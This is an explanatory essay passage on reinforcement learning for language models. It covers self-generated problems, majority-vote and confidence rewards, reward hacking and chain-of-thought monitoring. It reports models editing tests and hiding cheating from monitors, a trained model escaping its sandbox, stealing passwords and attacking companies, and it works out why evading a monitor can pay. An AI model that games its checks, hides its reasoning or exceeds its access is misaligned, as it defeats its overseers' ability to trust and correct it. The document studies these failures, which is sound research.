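If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every attempt's reward equals the average and the model doesn't change. A model can therefore learn only from problems it sometimes solves. In a real model, the update also applies to every token of an attempt, including the reasoning before the answer. If bad reasoning happens to end in a passing answer, training makes that reasoning more likely too.

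### How much still comes from imitation

As of late 2026, agents built on language models can work at a computer for many hours, writing and running programs and keeping notes for later sessions. Some have broken into other people's systems. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an incident in which a model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

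Byrnes claims that agents like these still choose their actions mainly by imitation, and some findings fit this claim. Shafayat and colleagues mention a result in which training on one problem worked as well as training on 1,200, which would be strange if the model were learning mathematics from the reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement may mostly sharpen what a model already does, and that scores can rise even when the rewards are spurious.

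The two-answer model suggests how far reinforcement can move an imitator. With exact averages, a right answer that starts at a probability of 1% reaches 50% in fewer than 60 updates, while one that starts at one in a million takes about 500,000. Imitation thus determines which behaviours can realistically be found and rewarded, but reinforcement can turn a behaviour that was merely uncommon in the imitator into the usual one. Byrnes's claim is safest for a model trained with little reinforcement, and it gets weaker as developers do more.

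### A model that sets its own problems

A model learns only from problems that it sometimes solves, so it needs a steady supply of problems at the right level of difficulty. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues have the model write its own. It plays two roles, a proposer that invents small programming problems and a solver that attempts them.

Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might double a number and add 3, so an input of 4 gives 11. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives 11, or write the program from examples. Python runs the code and checks the answer, so the solver's reward is an ordinary checkable one.

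The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate over several attempts. It is 1 minus that rate, or nothing if no attempt succeeds:

| Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for old kinds of problem and has to find harder ones. Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress has a similar effect, but here the solve rate is only a proxy for progress. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which of four numbers will come out. This is a form of the noisy TV problem, because the solve rate stays near 0.25 and the proposer keeps receiving a reward of about 0.75 although the solver learns nothing.

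In the experiments, the models practised only on programming but also improved at mathematics. A general model with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.9 points, and a version specialised in code gained 15.2. Code models that other researchers had trained with checkable rewards had gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. The method's overall benefit grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter code model to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. A version built on Meta's Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote reasoning that worried the researchers, who called this an "uh-oh moment".

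The name *Absolute Zero* means that this stage of training used no human-written problems. The models had already learned from human text, and a Python interpreter outside the models still checked their answers.

### Majority vote as a judge

For many questions, no program can check the answer. One substitute is to ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Each attempt then gets a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise.

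Voting often works because correct attempts agree on the same answer, while wrong ones tend to give different answers. But if the six failing attempts in the earlier example all gave the same wrong answer, that answer would win the vote by six to two. Each wrong attempt would get a weight of 0.25 and each right one −0.75, so the update would be exactly reversed. The probability of the right answer would fall from 25% to about 19%, and the wrong answer would probably win the next vote by more. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right.

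Shafayat and colleagues tested majority vote on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. At each training step, they sampled 32 attempts at each of 16 problems. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of three problem sets and tested the copies on competition questions from outside those sets.

At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. At its best, it scored roughly twice as high as the original model with each of the three training sets. With two of them, this matched the best result from training on true answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, performance peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the score eventually reached by training on true answers, and then collapsed.

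The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model's outputs had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward, since attempts that always give the same answer always agree. A longer run on one of the easier sets also collapsed.

The model did not collapse when the researchers trained it on only the 30 problems from a single competition. Its attempts at each problem soon agreed, so the updates stopped changing the model, and its accuracy stayed high. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the attempts disagree, so training keeps pushing the model toward giving the same answer to every problem.

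The researchers tried three remedies:

- They held back 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers and stopped training when accuracy on those peaked. This kept most of the gain.
- They took all the votes from a frozen copy of the original model. Training was stable and did about as well, but labels from a frozen model can't improve as the learner does.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse and brought the model close to the level of one trained on true answers to the whole set.

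The size of the majority is a good enough guide for picking the easy problems without true answers, but knowing when to stop requires some true answers. The 1% sample serves the same purpose as Mittal and Gupta's sealed audit, and it reintroduces a small amount of outside judgment.

### Confidence as a judge

A model can also earn reward for confidence in its own output. One such reward, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal across all tokens. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 prediction scores 0 bits, a 90–10 prediction 0.74 and a 99–1 prediction 2.33. The score keeps growing as the model becomes more certain, regardless of whether its answer is right.

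*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared the two self-made rewards over long training runs. The only combination of model and subject that stayed stable was a small mathematics model trained on mathematics, and only with majority vote. With self-certainty, it collapsed after about 200 steps. When a general model of the same size was trained on science questions with majority vote, its reward spiked and its performance then declined. With self-certainty, its training broke down completely.

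According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), it is still unclear when training without labels works. The paper lists several kinds of failure in earlier work, including collapse, reinforcement of the model's own preferences and loss of a right answer the model could once produce. The successes mostly involve models that were already good at the subject. That limits how useful these rewards could be for an AGI, which would need them most where nobody, including the agent, knows the answers.

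### Cheating on the tests

Keeping an outside judge prevents the model from just agreeing with itself, but the model can still exploit the judge. In this field, such specification gaming is usually called "reward hacking". According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), current agents often write code that merely returns the answers the tests expect, or tamper with the tests. They sometimes do this after being told not to, and even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning.

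Reward hacking need not involve any thought about reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward seeking, in which a model works out what would score highly and does that. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking without seeking reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for example if it considers faking its test results, decides that a grader would probably notice, and solves the problem properly. Its behaviour looks perfect but might change if the model thought the grader was less careful.

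Baum explains why training can favour cheating even when a monitor punishes it. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, and cheating always passes the tests. A monitor catches 20% of the cheating and gives it a reward of −1 instead of 1. Cheating earns an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0.4 for honest work. If the monitor catches 35%, the average for cheating falls to 0.3. But if further training teaches the model to hide its cheating so well that the monitor catches only 5%, the average rises to 0.9.

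More training can therefore make the model less safe, which Baum considers the method's basic fault. The model may come to treat safety rules as obstacles, although the rules are also evidence of what its developers want. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow the rules in only one of them.

### What cheating teaches a model

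In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The researchers had given the models information about possible cheats, either in the prompt or in extra training documents, and then trained them on tasks where those cheats worked.

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The models worked on programming problems with three built-in loopholes, one involving a settings file that the testing program reads. Passing the tests counted four times as much as writing the reasoning in the right format.

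When the prompt included a description of the cheats and an instruction not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most versions of the training. In another set-up, where the models learned about the cheats only from about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and research papers, two of the four learned to cheat.

The effects on broader misalignment were uneven. One 7-billion-parameter model that had read the articles scored 12.8% for overall misalignment. More than four fifths of that came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. A second run of the same model scored 10.0%, and two runs of a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 6%. Some models that read the articles became more misaligned before any reinforcement, a result Anthropic had not seen. Golechha and colleagues conclude that these conditions reliably produce cheating but not broader misalignment.

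In a later, much larger version at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, escaped from its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

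Hacker-Opus often wrote about satisfying the grader or getting a high score. It seemed well behaved when no grader was apparent, and the researchers found no sign that it cared about reward beyond the current task. In this, it resembled an AIXI agent whose lifetime ends with the task.

This is the evidence on language models that Turner's essay lacked, and it fits the essay's concession that a broad mix of tasks may strengthen thoughts about reward. All 80 environments were open to cheating, so a habit of looking for the grader was useful in every one. However, the experimenters chose those environments for their flaws, so the result is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

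Cheating in training may still help explain real incidents, and Qi and colleagues think it is a plausible risk factor for them. Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and could not identify a single root cause. It admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned of anything so severe, and it also found that biased reasoning had decreased over successive models.

### Rewarding a model's account of itself

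Language models write out their reasoning, which allows a kind of self-monitoring that most of the other designs don't. MIRI quotes a finding that 72% of cheating episodes include an explicit rationale, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch many of them. Developers may be tempted to penalize the model for what the monitor finds.

Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts also apply to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any released model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

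Over the run, features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning. Someone who judged the model by those words alone would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

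In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, talk about cheating stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's explanation, although it is only one comparison.

Training shapes a model's account of itself like any other output. Once the account affects the reward, the model can get more reward by cheating less or by disclosing less of its cheating, and the second may be easier to learn. Developers can still read the account, as long as they don't use it in training. One of Byrnes's readers raised the same worry about rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts.

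A model's reasoning can be misleading even when training doesn't reward or penalise what it says. Some of Golechha and colleagues' models worked on a genuine solution in their reasoning and then cheated, although the reasoning was rewarded only for its format. This happened more often when training also penalised the model for moving far from its starting point.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a way to use a monitor without teaching the model to evade it. When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove after training. The model loses no reward when the monitor flags an attempt, so it has less to gain from hiding its cheating. In their experiments, removing these parameters also prevented some cheating that the monitor could not detect.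 They have tested the method only with small models and simple monitors.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026) covers a report claiming that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given Google's experience, it matters whether that claim is based on checking the finished work or on reading what the models wrote about it.

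### Thirty hours without a reward

Agents built on trained models can also be left alone with no reward. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT put 13 copies of an agent called Eko on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko was an ordinary coding assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.7, with a simulated body and files for its memories. A program started it with the word "Begin" and prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. The island reset every hour, and the agent kept only its files.

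The agents climbed hills, built towers, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and ran experiments. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown mid-jump, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed. Some agents rested, answering each prompt to continue with a single full stop.

The researchers then gave each agent an hour on each of four tasks and compared it with agents that had never seen the island. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, while the newcomers averaged 3.5. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, compared with two of the newcomers. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

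All of this learning was in the notes, since the model's parameters never changed. When the researchers deleted every mention of how to make new blocks by throwing the rock, one agent's average fell from six towers to two. But one agent built taller towers after the researchers removed a false note saying that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them.

Some agents settled into a routine. One drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, each time checking a list of earlier figures and choosing a shape that was missing. It never reached a raised platform, because it never found out how to jump onto one. The agent had largely stopped learning about the island, but no reward kept the routine going, so this isn't a pathological loop in the usual sense. Drawing each new figure probably took no skill that the agent lacked. PowerPlay would reject such a task, because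 it accepts only tasks that the old solver cannot do.

Another agent celebrated a record of 50 juggling catches, then detected that they had happened too fast to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. This self-monitoring was useful, whereas Eurisko's H59 took undeserved credit by adding its name to other rules' discoveries.

The agent had no reward during the thirty hours, but training had already shaped the model's habits, and one of its files described Eko as curious and easily bored. The researchers also ran five agents without that description. Many of the activities were recognisably human, which fits Byrnes's view that these models imitate people. The study suggests that a trained model can keep itself busy, and learn something, without any of the reward signals in the other designs. It is unknown how long this would last in a world that didn't reset.

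### The test file in Room 4

Suppose a language-model agent trains in the building and receives a reward of 1 for each puzzle solution that passes its tests. The agent can edit the tests, which are in a file on the terminal in Room 4. It receives no reward for the screen or the panel, so training does not reinforce staying with either.

Suppose that, of 32 attempts at a puzzle, three solve it honestly, 28 fail honestly and one edits the file so that everything passes. The average reward is 4/32 = 0.125, so the edit gets a weight of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, the same as each honest solution. The 31 honest attempts earn an average reward of 3/31, or about 0.097, so their average weight is about −0.028. The edit also works on every puzzle, whereas an honest solution mostly helps with similar ones.

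If no attempt ever edits the file, training can't directly strengthen the habit of editing it, and the agent may stay out of Room 4, as Turner would expect. An agent that had learned elsewhere to look for graders, as Hacker-Opus did, might go to Room 4 on its first day. Making the file read-only would stop the edit, but the agent could still copy the expected answers from it, so it would be safer to keep the tests outside the building.

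Without the tests, the agent's reward would again depend on its own judgment. An agent rewarded by majority vote could give the same answer to every puzzle in the workshop and earn 1 each time. If the agent set its own problems, as in *Absolute Zero*, it could also get stuck on the screen in Room 1 again, because the proposer could keep earning reward for asking about the next pattern, which the solver can only guess.
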